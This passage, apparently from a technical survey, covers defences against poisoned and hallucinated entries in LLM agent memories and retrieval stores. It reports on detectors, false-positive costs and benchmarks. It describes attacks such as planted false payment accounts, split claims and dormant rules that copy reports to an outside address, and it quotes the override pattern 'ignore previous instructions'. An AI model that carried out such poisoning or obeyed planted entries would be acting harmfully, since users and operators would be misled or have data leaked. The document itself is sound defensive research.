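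Search rank helps settle ties only if true entries tend to rank higher. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where companies have worked for decades to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. In a private document store, rank often just measures similarity to the question, which attackers try to increase. The texts that Zou and colleagues planted took nearly all of the top five places. Xiang and colleagues did not rely on rank or timestamps because attackers can manipulate both. For company documents, Shen and colleagues suggest using the author's seniority, how often people open the document, and when someone last updated it, though an insider could exploit some of these signals.

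The system could also tell the user about a disagreement instead of silently removing the minority entries. Shen and colleagues propose that future versions detect when several large sets of documents disagree, then either summarise each position or ask the user a clarifying question. In the payment example, the agent could show both account numbers and wait for confirmation before sending money.

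*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses credibility scores instead of counting votes. It breaks documents into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model scores each statement in advance, and the system combines this score with the statement's relevance to the question. A true statement could therefore survive among many false ones. But the model needs some basis for its score, and it is unlikely to have learned in training whether a company's supplier payments go to the account ending in 2090 or 4417.

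## Hallucinated entries that the system writes itself

An agent's memory can hold the wrong account number for supplier payments even if nobody has attacked it. The model that writes the entries sometimes misreads a conversation or fills a gap with a plausible detail, and the system stores the result like any other note. The best way to check for such errors is usually to compare the entry with the passage it came from.

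### Where honest errors arise

One source of errors is extraction, in which a model turns a conversation into separate facts. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who has become fascinated by parrots and is reconsidering an earlier dislike of them, but the memory system records that the user dislikes parrots. In another example, the assistant wrongly recalls that a friend named Mark supported the user. The user replies that it was Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

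Summaries often lose who said something and whether the user agreed. Without that information, a suggestion that the user turned down could return later as the user's own preference. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) scored how well three memory systems preserved this information. A-MEM scored 64.5 percent, Graphiti 41.9 percent and Mem0 17.7 percent. The same systems scored between 71 and 100 percent at keeping the history of a fact. Some systems also lose the content itself. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that models given the relevant entries from certain systems did clearly worse than models given the original conversation turns.

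Merging old entries can combine statements that do not belong together. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) warns that a merged memory may contradict itself if the agent misjudges which fragment has priority. When a model repeatedly rewrites its memory, it also carries wrong claims forward, a problem that *KEEPER* (2026) calls self-consistency bias.

Many agents store their own answers and actions as examples for later tasks. In ordinary use nobody marks these as right or wrong, so the agent or a related model usually grades them. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines what happens when the grades are too generous and the agent treats a wrong solution as a good example.

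### One invented detail, stored twice

Suppose Mira tells her assistant: "My sister recommends the pottery class on Thursday evenings. I might try it."

1. The assistant summarises the session and stores "Mira attends a pottery class on Thursday evenings."
2. Two weeks later, Mira asks for a good evening to call a client. The assistant retrieves the entry and suggests Tuesday, because she has pottery on Thursdays. Mira accepts Tuesday and doesn't comment on the pottery.
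3. The assistant summarises this session too and stores "Mira chose Tuesday for the call because of her Thursday pottery class."

The store now holds two entries from different sessions that agree, although both come from one misread sentence. If Mira later mentions that her Thursdays are free, a contradiction check will find two entries that contradict her one statement.

A system could try to count both entries as one piece of evidence. Li and colleagues tested such rules in their shared memory for six agents. The rules counted near-copies once and required two independent sources for each claim. These rules admitted 12 to 31 percent of the false claims but only 5 to 13 percent of the true ones. They would work poorly for a personal assistant, because users mention many true things only once.

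### Measuring extraction, updating and answers separately

HaluMem scores separately whether a system stores false facts, fails to update old ones, or misuses correct entries, because a wrong answer could come from any of the three. Chen and colleagues invented 20 users, wrote a timeline of events for each, and had a model turn the events into conversations. They know which facts a system should store because they wrote the facts first. The standard version has about 15,000 reference memories and 3,467 questions, and GPT-4o scores the systems. The table shows results for five systems.

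| System | Reference memories found | Accuracy of stored entries | Assistant's false remarks stored | Required updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 43% | 26% | 53% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 35% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 48% | 16% | 54% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 47% | 55% |

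For the fourth column, the researchers had the assistant mention false details that the user neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS and Supermemory stored about half of them. Memobase stored fewer, but it also missed most of the true facts.

Entries that matched a reference memory scored between 86 and 92 percent for accuracy. The published totals imply that the remaining entries averaged 4 to 15 percent, so they are the main reason that overall accuracy was only 61 percent. Some of them must be inventions, but others may record remarks that the reference list leaves out, so the share of invented entries may be below 39 percent.

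The benchmark's hallucination rate for updates is below 2 percent for every system, but it is calculated as a share of all the updates a system should have made, and most systems skipped more than half of those. Among the updates that systems did make, the share of wrong ones ranged from about 0.7 percent for MemOS to 10 percent for Memobase. A skipped update also causes harm, because the outdated entry stays in the store and looks current.

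Adding irrelevant conversation made the entries less accurate. In a longer version with about a million tokens per user, accuracy fell from 61 to 30 percent for Supermemory and from 60 to 44 percent for MemOS, which now stored 71 percent of the assistant's false remarks.

*TRUSTMEM* (2026), a newer system, still misses many facts. Its verifier checks whether each change to memory keeps what was valid, includes the new evidence and adds nothing unsupported. On the standard version of HaluMem, the system found 57 percent of the reference memories and omitted 49 percent of the updates. Its extraction F1, which combines the share of memories found with the accuracy of the matching entries, was 69.5 percent, 12 points above Mem0, the strongest earlier system in its comparison on this measure. However, MemOS scored 79.7 percent in the original HaluMem results, so TRUSTMEM may not be the best system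 at extraction.

### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

Incorrect stored actions can cause new errors of the same kind. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that query hospital records, plan a car's path and classify network attacks. For each new task, the agent retrieved the most similar past tasks as examples. The more closely the new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when that output was wrong.

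The researchers compared four rules for adding memories, mostly using GPT-4o mini. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed set of correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
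| Store what matches the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything worked worse than keeping a fixed set of examples, though the difference was negligible for the network-attack agent. Storing only what a language model approved helped the hospital-records agent a lot, but the driving agent still did worse than with its fixed examples. The last rule worked best for all three agents, but it requires correct answers, which an operator rarely has.

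To isolate the effect of bad memories, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent did better at once, and its advantage over the normal version grew as the run went on, so the errors were accumulating. This happened both when the normal version stored everything and when a language model chose what to store. Deleting memories that had led to poor results also requires a good judge. It raised accuracy on network attacks from 63 to 68 percent when the correct answers were the standard, but lowered it from 61 to 53 percent when a language model was the judge.

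Deleting a faulty entry may not remove the error permanently, according to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). The paper describes a cycle in which an agent writes a wrong rule, acts on it and records its actions. A model later studies those records and derives the same wrong rule from them. Deleting the original rule leaves the records in place, so the rule can return.

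Their remedy keeps the records of actions and derives new guidance for each task, then discards that guidance afterwards. They compared this with a version that stored the guidance, using two models on household tasks and online shopping. Discarding the guidance raised the success rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. The largest gain was with Llama 4 Scout on household tasks, where the rate rose from 26.7 to 54.7 percent.

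This supports storing fewer conclusions, but it is weaker evidence for the cycle. In most of the six settings the researchers audited, rules derived from actions taken under a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect too. But they counted a rule as suspect if the agent did worse in tasks where it retrieved the rule, so some rules may look suspect only because the agent retrieved them for harder tasks. The researchers call the audit descriptive.

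Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, simulated a store that an agent reads from and adds to but never deletes from. The central idea fits in one equation. Suppose a store has *n* entries, a share *f* of them false, and the model's next entry is false with probability *g*(*f*). The expected change in the false share is

$$\Delta f=\frac{g(f)-f}{n+1}$$

When a store has 20 entries and 30 percent of them are false, adding an entry with a 50 percent chance of being false raises the false share by about one percentage point on average. If the chance is 10 percent, the share falls by the same amount, because true entries dilute the false ones. A store can therefore lose its errors or fill with them, depending on how readily the model copies what it retrieves. In the simulation, most runs ended near one of those extremes.

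When every retrieved entry was false, models copied the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent of the time for those they knew best. Copying is probably common for personal memories, because details such as a user's evening plans are not in any training data. The simulation retrieved entries at random, and ranking them by embedding instead changed the share of stores that errors took over by 50 percentage points. The simulation therefore explains a mechanism but can't predict how often errors take over real stores.

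### Testing whether the source supports the entry

A groundedness check tests whether the source passage entails the entry, meaning that the entry must be true if the passage is. The check has four steps.

1. The system keeps the source passage with the entry, along with a label for who said each part.
2. It splits the entry into claims.
3. For each claim, an NLI model or a language model decides whether the passage entails it, contradicts it or does neither.
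4. The system stores the entailed claims. It has the model rewrite the others, or quarantines them.

Suppose the assistant had written "Mira's sister recommended a Thursday pottery class, and Mira attends it."

| Claim | Mira's words | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's sister recommended a Thursday pottery class. | "My sister recommends the pottery class on Thursday evenings." | Entailed | Store it |
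| Mira attends the class. | "I might try it." | Neither | Rewrite it as "Mira might try the class" |

A contradiction check would accept both claims, because someone who might try a class could end up attending it. A groundedness check is stricter because it requires positive support.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, have a language model rate how strongly a context *c* supports a claim *m*. A rating of 1 means full support, 0.5 means the context is ambiguous and 0 means it contradicts the claim. The model rates the claim *K* times, and the system stores it if the average reaches a threshold τ:

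$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k(m,c)\ge\tau$$

They recommend *K* = 5 and τ = 0.7. Ratings of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 average 0.94, so the system would store the claim about the sister. Ratings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 average 0.40, so it would reject the claim about attendance.

Zhang and Li tested this check on three sets in which half the facts were false. The rates below follow from their published precision and recall.

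| Model | Synthetic texts: detection rate | LoCoMo: detection rate | LoCoMo: false positive rate | MSC: detection rate | MSC: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% | 70% | 42% | 46% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 86% | 40% | 66% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7% | 78% | 48% | 37% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8% | 84% | 32% | 56% | 7% |

Only the synthetic set tests whether a source supports an entry. It contains 2,000 facts generated from five short texts, such as a recipe and a library record. The check rejected almost none of the correct facts. Zhang and Li treat this result as an upper limit because the texts are unambiguous and many of the errors are obvious.

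For LoCoMo and MSC, two collections of long conversations, the researchers used a different test. They changed one detail of a true fact and wrote a new conversation turn that stated the false version. The check then looked for support in memory, where the true fact was already stored, because the turn itself would have supported the false claim. These results therefore show how well the method compares a new statement with existing entries, and they come from only 50 and 41 pairs of facts.

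The results still suggest where a groundedness check will be less reliable. The false positive rate was high on LoCoMo, which Zhang and Li attribute to facts that speakers only imply or spread over many turns. If Mira mentions in one session that the class meets on Thursdays and in another that she has signed up, neither passage alone entails the entry "Mira has signed up for a Thursday class". Zhang and Li recommend the method more for entries based on documents or tool results than for those based on long conversations.

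All the errors in these tests were planted. Changing Sweden to Germany produces a clear mismatch, but a model that drops the word "might" when summarising leaves every name and number intact. These experiments did not measure detection rates for real summarising errors, which could be lower.

A faster version asks for one yes-or-no answer and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. It took 23 to 28 milliseconds per fact, compared with about 260 to 360 for the slower version's five ratings. It matched or beat the slower version on the synthetic texts but did worse on LoCoMo with all four models.

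### Agreement across repeated extractions

A system can also extract facts from the same passage several times and keep only those that appear in most of the results. This removes errors that occur by chance. If a model has a probability *p* of inventing a particular detail each time, and the attempts are independent, the detail appears in at least three of five extractions with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

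For *p* = 0.1, this is about 0.9 percent, so the vote removes most such errors. For *p* = 0.8, it is 94 percent, so the vote raises the error's chance of being stored and makes it look better supported. Ambiguous passages can cause this kind of error because the model repeatedly makes the same wrong guess about them.

Language models repeat their errors. *KEEPER* cites earlier work that found consistent errors across independent samples. Zhang and Li's results suggest the same, although they repeated the rating rather than the extraction. With Qwen2.5-32B and a self-adjusting threshold, one rating per fact let through about 74 of the 1,000 false facts in the synthetic set, and ten ratings let through about 59. Most of the errors that passed one rating also passed ten. A different model might make different mistakes, but some of its errors may still overlap with the first model's, because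 models often learn from similar text.

Agreement is even less useful as a check once the store already contains errors. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, a rule that admitted only consistent new entries helped a false majority grow, and the share of false entries rose to 99.3 percent with every model.

### Why checks built for attacks help less

A hallucinated entry has few of the features that most checks for planted entries rely on, because it comes from the usual writer, is fluently worded, may occur only once and need not lie close to any question. This is mostly inference, because the tests of source labels, embedding distances, clustering and perplexity described earlier used planted entries and so provide no detection rates for hallucinated ones. As an exception, a stored answer can lie very close to the question that produced it, but correct answers lie just as close, so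 flagging close entries would not separate true answers from false ones.

There is a little direct evidence on whether signals from inside the model can identify false memories. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) tested the size of the change in a model's internal state. In one setting, this signal alone had an AUC of 0.445, slightly worse than guessing. The paper's detector did better when it also used how the state was expected to change.

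It is also unclear how A-MemGuard's consistency check would handle details that a model invents. In tests by Li and colleagues, the check failed because the false claims had supporting sources.

### False sources that the model copies faithfully

A groundedness check has the same weakness, because it compares an entry with its source without checking whether the source is correct. If a web page gives the wrong closing time for a museum and the agent records it exactly, the entry passes because the page entails it. An entry that accurately records a false claim from a planted document passes for the same reason. Zhang and Li warn that users may mistake entries that pass their check for verified facts.

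The source can also be the model's own earlier mistake. In Mira's second session, the assistant said that she had pottery on Thursdays. A check that accepts the whole transcript as evidence would find support for the new entry in that statement. A stricter check that counts only what Mira said and what reliable tools returned would reject the new entry, because she never mentioned pottery in that session. To also correct the original entry, the system would need the first conversation, in which she said only that she might try the class.

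## False positives and what they cost

Every check described so far also flags some good entries. Bad entries are usually rare, so even a check with a low false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Because of these false alarms, the operator loses useful entries, reviewers' time, or both.

### Why most flags can be wrong

*CleanBase*, the audit that looks for groups of very similar texts, wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of the 2.68 million good documents in Natural Questions, or about 48,000. It caught about 452 of the 500 texts that the black-box PoisonedRAG attack had planted there, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags were correct.

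If π is the share of bad entries in the store, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, the precision of the flags is

$$P=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

The same rule is easier to apply to odds, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{D}{F}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When CleanBase flags a document, the odds that it was planted rise by a factor of about 50 (0.904/0.018). The odds before the audit were about 1 to 5,400, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 107. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1.8 percent to about 0.017 percent.

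Precision depends on the share of bad entries, not on the size of the store. The next table applies the same two rates to a store of 10,000 entries.

| Bad entries | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 452 | 171 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 178 | 34% |
| 10 | 9 | 180 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 180 | 0.5% |

Published tests tend to resemble the top rows. In FiQA, the store of financial texts, about half of CleanBase's flags were correct, but the researchers had planted 500 poisoned texts there too, or about one for every 115 good ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision misleads when a test contains more attacks than real use would. It recommends reporting false positives relative to the number of harmless cases, so readers can see how much work the alarms would create.

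Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits Stefan Axelsson with making this argument in 2000 about software that watches computer networks for intruders. It also applies to detectors that watch agents for signs of hijacking. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) ranked attacks above harmless runs well, with an AUC of 0.879. But if 2 percent of runs were attacks, only 7.6 percent of its alerts would be correct, and that share would fall to 0.4 percent if 0.1 percent of runs were attacks.

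### Whether anyone misses the removed documents

*CleanBase* acknowledges the large number of false flags but argues that they do little harm, because other documents contain the same knowledge. It tested this by removing everything the audit had flagged and then asking up to 500 ordinary questions per store. The share of questions for which the search returned at least one correct document fell only from 66.0 to 65.7 percent on average.

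Those questions may not have needed any of the removed documents, so the researchers also sampled wrongly flagged documents and had a language model write a question from each. Answers to these scored 83.4 out of 100 with the full store and 82.8 after CleanBase's removals.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the sample pooled the false flags of three detectors. On Natural Questions, one of the other detectors flagged 35.9 percent of good documents, so most of the questions for that dataset probably came from documents that CleanBase had kept. Also, the score measures the similarity between the embeddings of an answer and a reference answer, so a sentence that names the wrong chief executive could still score high.

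CleanBase also removes every member of a group it flags, so a document's closest copies are removed with it. Any replacement has to come from less similar texts that contain the same information. An encyclopedia may contain such texts, but an agent's memory often doesn't. If a check removes the only note about a user's nut allergy, no other entry can replace it. At a false positive rate of 1.8 percent, a memory of 10,000 good entries would lose 180 of them.

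### Four defences with no attacker present

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik measured what defences cost an agent when nobody attacks it. The study used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, with 200 questions that the conversations answer and 55 that they don't. An agent built on Mem0 stored memories from each conversation and then answered the questions. Bhowmik ran every condition three times and compared four simple defences:

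- Sanitisation blocks a turn that matches one of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions".
- Provenance checking blocks a turn that did not come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks a language model whether each turn looks suspicious before the agent stores anything from it.
- A read-time filter asks a language model whether to trust each of the ten memories retrieved for a question. The model sees neither the question nor the turn that the memory came from.

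The table counts decisions over all three runs. Accuracy is measured on the 200 answerable questions, and extra tokens are relative to what the agent uses without a defence.

| Defence | False flags | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance checking | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
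| Read-time filter | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

The zero for provenance checking has no practical meaning. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's and the check could never flag anything. Sanitisation had little to match in ordinary conversation and might do worse on other text, such as technical documents.

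The read-time filter's 2.2 percent affected many more questions than the figure suggests, because each question draws on ten memories. The filter withheld at least one memory from 14.9 percent of questions. If each drop were independent, the share would be

$$1-(1-0.022)^{10}\approx 20\%$$

The real share was lower because the filter mostly dropped the same few memories. It judged each memory without the question as input, so it often rejected the same one more than once, 2.4 times on average.

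An outside annotator examined 50 of the drops without knowing how they had affected the answers. The memory's content gave any justification for only two, and the annotator had marked both as unsure and left them for Bhowmik to decide. Of the other 48 drops, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question and 22 removed an unrelated one. In three of the 26 relevant cases, the agent answered correctly without the filter but wrongly with it.

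### How small a loss the study could detect

Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any defence, but could have missed a small one, because the 95 percent intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimates. To calculate the intervals, Bhowmik resampled the questions within each conversation 10,000 times, recomputed the change in accuracy each time and kept the middle 95 percent of the results.

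A rough calculation shows why the interval for the read-time filter is so wide. After a majority vote over the three runs, the filter had turned four correct answers wrong and six wrong answers correct. If each of those ten changes could equally well have gone either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 answers. That is 1.6 percent of 200 questions, which gives

$$1.96\times 1.6\approx 3.1\text{ points}$$

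on either side. The published interval runs from −2.6 to +3.8 points, so a true loss of two points remains possible. Narrowing it to one point on either side would take about 1,900 questions if answers changed at the same rate.

The 4.7-point gain with anomaly detection is not evidence of a benefit, although its interval excludes zero. When the detector blocks a turn, the system extracts different memories from later turns, and the interval does not account for this. Accuracy on one conversation moved by nine points under provenance checking, even though provenance checking never blocked anything.

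An earlier version of the study reported that the read-time filter lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the filtered runs had used GPT-4o mini both to judge memories and to answer questions, while the runs without a defence had answered with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In additional runs, changing the answering model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and adding the filter with the same model lowered it by another 1.5, though neither effect was distinguishable from zero. About two-thirds of the reported drop therefore came from the change of model. With Gemini in both conditions, the estimated effect was the 0.6-point gain shown in the table.

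The study covers one model, one memory system and minimal versions of the defences. It included no attacks, so it can't show whether the defences' benefits outweigh even their small downsides. Other checks can do far more harm. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents, in which a detector's false positives cut the share of tasks completed from 69.0 to 41.5 percent when there was no attack.

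### Side effects of PromptGuard and TrustRAG

PromptGuard, a classifier that Meta released in 2024 to recognise malicious instructions, flagged 35.9 percent of good documents on Natural Questions. It reads each document on its own, while TrustRAG clusters the retrieved documents and then has a language model examine them. *CleanBase* measured how both affected retrieval when nobody was attacking, and its figures are averages over six stores.

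| Defence | Good documents flagged in the store | Questions with a correct document retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 65.7% |
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 60.3% |
| TrustRAG | Does not scan the store | 55.4% |

PromptGuard flagged 0.3 percent of the scientific texts in SciFact but 57.5 percent of the Wikipedia passages in HotpotQA. Removing the flagged passages lowered the share of HotpotQA questions with a correct document from 81.0 to 65.2 percent. In FEVER, the share rose from 72.8 to 77.0 percent even though PromptGuard had flagged more than a third of the store, presumably because removing competing documents let some correct ones into the top five. An operator who looked only at this share would not notice how much of the store had been removed.

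TrustRAG did no damage on SciFact but lowered the share on HotpotQA from 81.0 to 60.4 percent. Its clustering is a likely cause, because good documents that answer the same question also resemble one another.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran several defences on four stores under the PoisonedRAG attack. TrustRAG's clustering stage alone removed 24.4 percent of good documents, and a contradiction check like the one in ReliabilityRAG removed 42.0 percent. The DRS detector flagged 10.3 percent of good documents at a threshold meant to flag 1 percent. Such rates are easy to overlook because 12 of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use.

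Meta's newer classifiers seem to raise fewer false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged 0.6 and 0.0 percent of harmless tool results on AgentDojo. These figures are not directly comparable with the 27.9 percent, because the test used tool results instead of stored documents. A detector's false alarm rate can also vary widely with the kind of text. ProtectAI v2, another detector, flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 30.1 percent of the tool results on AgentDojo and 66.9 percent of those on a second set of agent tasks.

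### Good entries that look suspicious

The first note on a new project lies far from everything already in the store, so an outlier check may flag it. In *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers*, Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia (2026) studied two collections of French news and found that some articles a topic model had first classed as noise later turned out to be among the first on a new topic. A classifier trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones partly predicted which ones, with an F1 of 0.76 to 0.80. The operator should therefore be able to clear some false alarms by keeping the flagged entries and checking them again once more texts on the subject have arrived.

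A true correction contradicts what the store says, just as a planted claim does. Kumar and Sahaym describe attacks that exploit this resemblance by presenting a false answer as the latest information or adding dates and signs of authority. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* describes two ways a memory system can fail when handling corrections. If it resists change too strongly, valid updates fail, and if it changes too easily, rumours and invented values replace good entries. Wording alone rarely shows whether a correction is valid, so the check also needs information about who supplied it.

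Legitimate copies of a document can form the tight groups that clustering methods look for. CleanBase's false positive rate was highest on HotpotQA, at 4.0 percent, or about 209,000 documents. HotpotQA's documents come from Wikipedia, which has many short articles that follow a template, such as those on villages in one district. These may explain part of the rate.

*RAGSentinel* drops retrieved documents that lie too far from the consensus, which may include legitimate documents that present a minority view. On disputed questions, this can help an attacker. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes attacks that plant accurate documents all supporting one side. If these outnumber the other documents, a filter based on agreement could remove the remaining evidence for the other side.

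Manuals and security advice contain the commands and vocabulary that detectors associate with attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested StruQ, a method that trains a model to resist planted instructions. The trained model refused about 70 percent of harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" or "override", including a note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. With SecAlign, a similar method, the refusal rate was 3 to 7 percent for such texts on general subjects but 45 to 65 percent for those about security.

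Raising the threshold does not always reduce false alarms on security texts. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the strongest detector gave many harmless security texts a near-certain attack score. Training on more harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on texts the researchers had curated, but most false alarms on texts from outside sources remained.

### Choosing a threshold from the cost of each error

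Suppose a check can estimate the probability *p* that an entry is bad. Keeping a bad entry costs *C*ₖ and removing a good one costs *C*ᵣ. Removal has the lower expected cost if

$$p\,C_k>(1-p)\,C_r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+\rho},\quad \rho=\frac{C_k}{C_r}$$

Kumar and Sahaym use this rule to set thresholds. The threshold is 50 percent if both errors are equally harmful, and 1 percent if keeping a bad entry is 99 times as harmful as removing a good one. A false payment account could justify the lower threshold, but a doubtful note about a favourite restaurant would not.

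The rule also works in reverse, to judge an existing check. A document that CleanBase flags on Natural Questions has only about a 0.9 percent chance of being planted. Deleting every flagged document would therefore make sense only if keeping a planted one did more than 107 times as much harm as losing a good one.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) makes a similar judgement informally. Its filter removes retrieved passages that receive an unusual amount of attention from the model, and on clean search results it removed 24 percent of passages on average. The researchers accept this loss because removing a few good passages does less harm than keeping a planted one, and accuracy without an attack fell by only 4 to 6 percent. This reasoning depends on having several good passages for each question. If an agent retrieves only one relevant memory and the filter removes it, the agent has no relevant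 memory left to use.

The rule also requires realistic probabilities, which many detectors do not provide. If a detector was trained on equal numbers of good and planted texts, a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that an entry is planted in a store where only one entry in 5,000 is. Kumar and Sahaym found that their cost-based threshold changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test settings, because the scores were so close to the extremes that any reasonable threshold selected the same documents.

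Running a second check on the flagged entries can raise precision without a stricter threshold. Suppose the second check detects 80 percent of planted texts and flags 5 percent of good ones, and its errors are independent of CleanBase's. The odds that a flagged entry is planted then rise 16-fold, and precision on Natural Questions rises from 0.9 percent to 13 percent, but the detection rate falls from 90 percent to 72 percent. Real checks often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

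### Quarantine, review or deletion

Human review is a third option besides keeping or removing an entry. Suppose keeping a bad entry causes a loss of 100, removing a good one causes a loss of 20, and a review causes a loss of 2 and always gives the right answer. If *p* is the probability that the entry is bad, the expected loss is 100*p* for keeping it and 20(1 − *p*) for removing it. Review has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 2 and 90 percent. A less reliable reviewer would narrow that range.

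Reviewing the flags on Natural Questions at one minute each would take about 810 hours, or 20 working weeks. At the same rate, reviewing the flags in a store of 10,000 entries with ten bad ones would take about three hours. An operator with more flags than it can review could first check the entries that can trigger payments, share private data or change permissions.

Deletion should usually be the last step in handling a suspect entry. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that operators first quarantine the entry and record what the agent derived from it, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to reconstruct an incident. Quarantine also lets operators restore an entry that was flagged by mistake.

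Some entries contain both true and harmful content. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven ways to clean a memory that contained 30 planted entries of five kinds. The most successful method deleted everything from untrusted sources, which removed four of the five kinds. It failed on instructions hidden inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source, where deletion would also have destroyed the true fact. *memorywire*'s recovery tool quarantines such entries for a person to review.

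| Situation | Sensible action |
|---|---|
| Only a statistical flag | Quarantine the entry and check it again when more entries on the subject exist |
| The entry could trigger a payment or share private data | Quarantine it and ask a person before any use |
| A true fact and a planted instruction in one entry | Have a person separate them and restore the fact |
| Evidence from outside the store shows that the entry is false | Save a copy outside the search, then delete the entry and correct whatever the agent derived from it |
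| The user asks the agent to forget something | Delete it, including copies and summaries |

After a deletion, the operator needs to check that the content is gone. In the repair task in *MemSecBench* (2026), an agent is told to compare suspicious memories with authoritative documents, delete or correct only those it can confirm as unsafe, and then search the memory again. The second search can reveal a summary or copy that the deletion missed.

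## What the checks miss

A check that raises few false alarms can still let many bad entries through. Most of the tests described so far tried one or two checks on one or two attacks, so their miss rates are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues ran twelve defences on the same planted entries, so their results show more clearly which entries get past which checks.

### Single false entries, split claims and dormant entries

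Their benchmark, MemPoison, has 1,227 cases. Each contains a short true history, one or more planted entries, and a later task that the model would handle differently if it relied on those entries. The cases fall into three classes:

- A single false entry states the whole falsehood, such as a wrong account for supplier payments (353 cases).
- A split claim spreads the falsehood over several entries that look harmless on their own, such as a note that payments have moved to a second account and another with that account's number (253 cases).
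- A dormant entry has no effect until a certain situation arises. One example is a rule to copy an outside address on every end-of-month report (621 cases).

Without a defence, the planted entries succeeded in 62.6 percent of tests on average. The rate ranged from 54.7 percent for GPT-4o to 66.9 percent for GPT-5, so a more capable model was not necessarily safer. The average depends on the mix of cases, because dormant entries succeed most often and make up half of the benchmark.

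These rates may be too high. A program scored the answers by comparing their words with the true and false targets. Two people checked a sample of the answers and judged that about a quarter of those the program had counted as successful attacks were ambiguous. The same program scored every defence, though, so comparisons between defences are more reliable than the absolute rates.

The table shows attack success for eight of the tested configurations. Clean accuracy is the share of tasks the model completes correctly when nobody has planted anything.

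| Defence | Single false entry | Split claim | Dormant entry | All cases | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
| Novelty filter | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| PromptGuard | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% | 93.3% |
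| Removal of suspicious wording | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 93.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| Novelty, consistency and source weights combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

The perplexity filter even made single false entries slightly more successful, presumably because it also rejected true entries that would have competed with them.

### Why contradiction worked better than novelty

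The novelty filter and the consistency check are both simple formulas. For a new entry *x* and a trusted entry *m*, the consistency check computes

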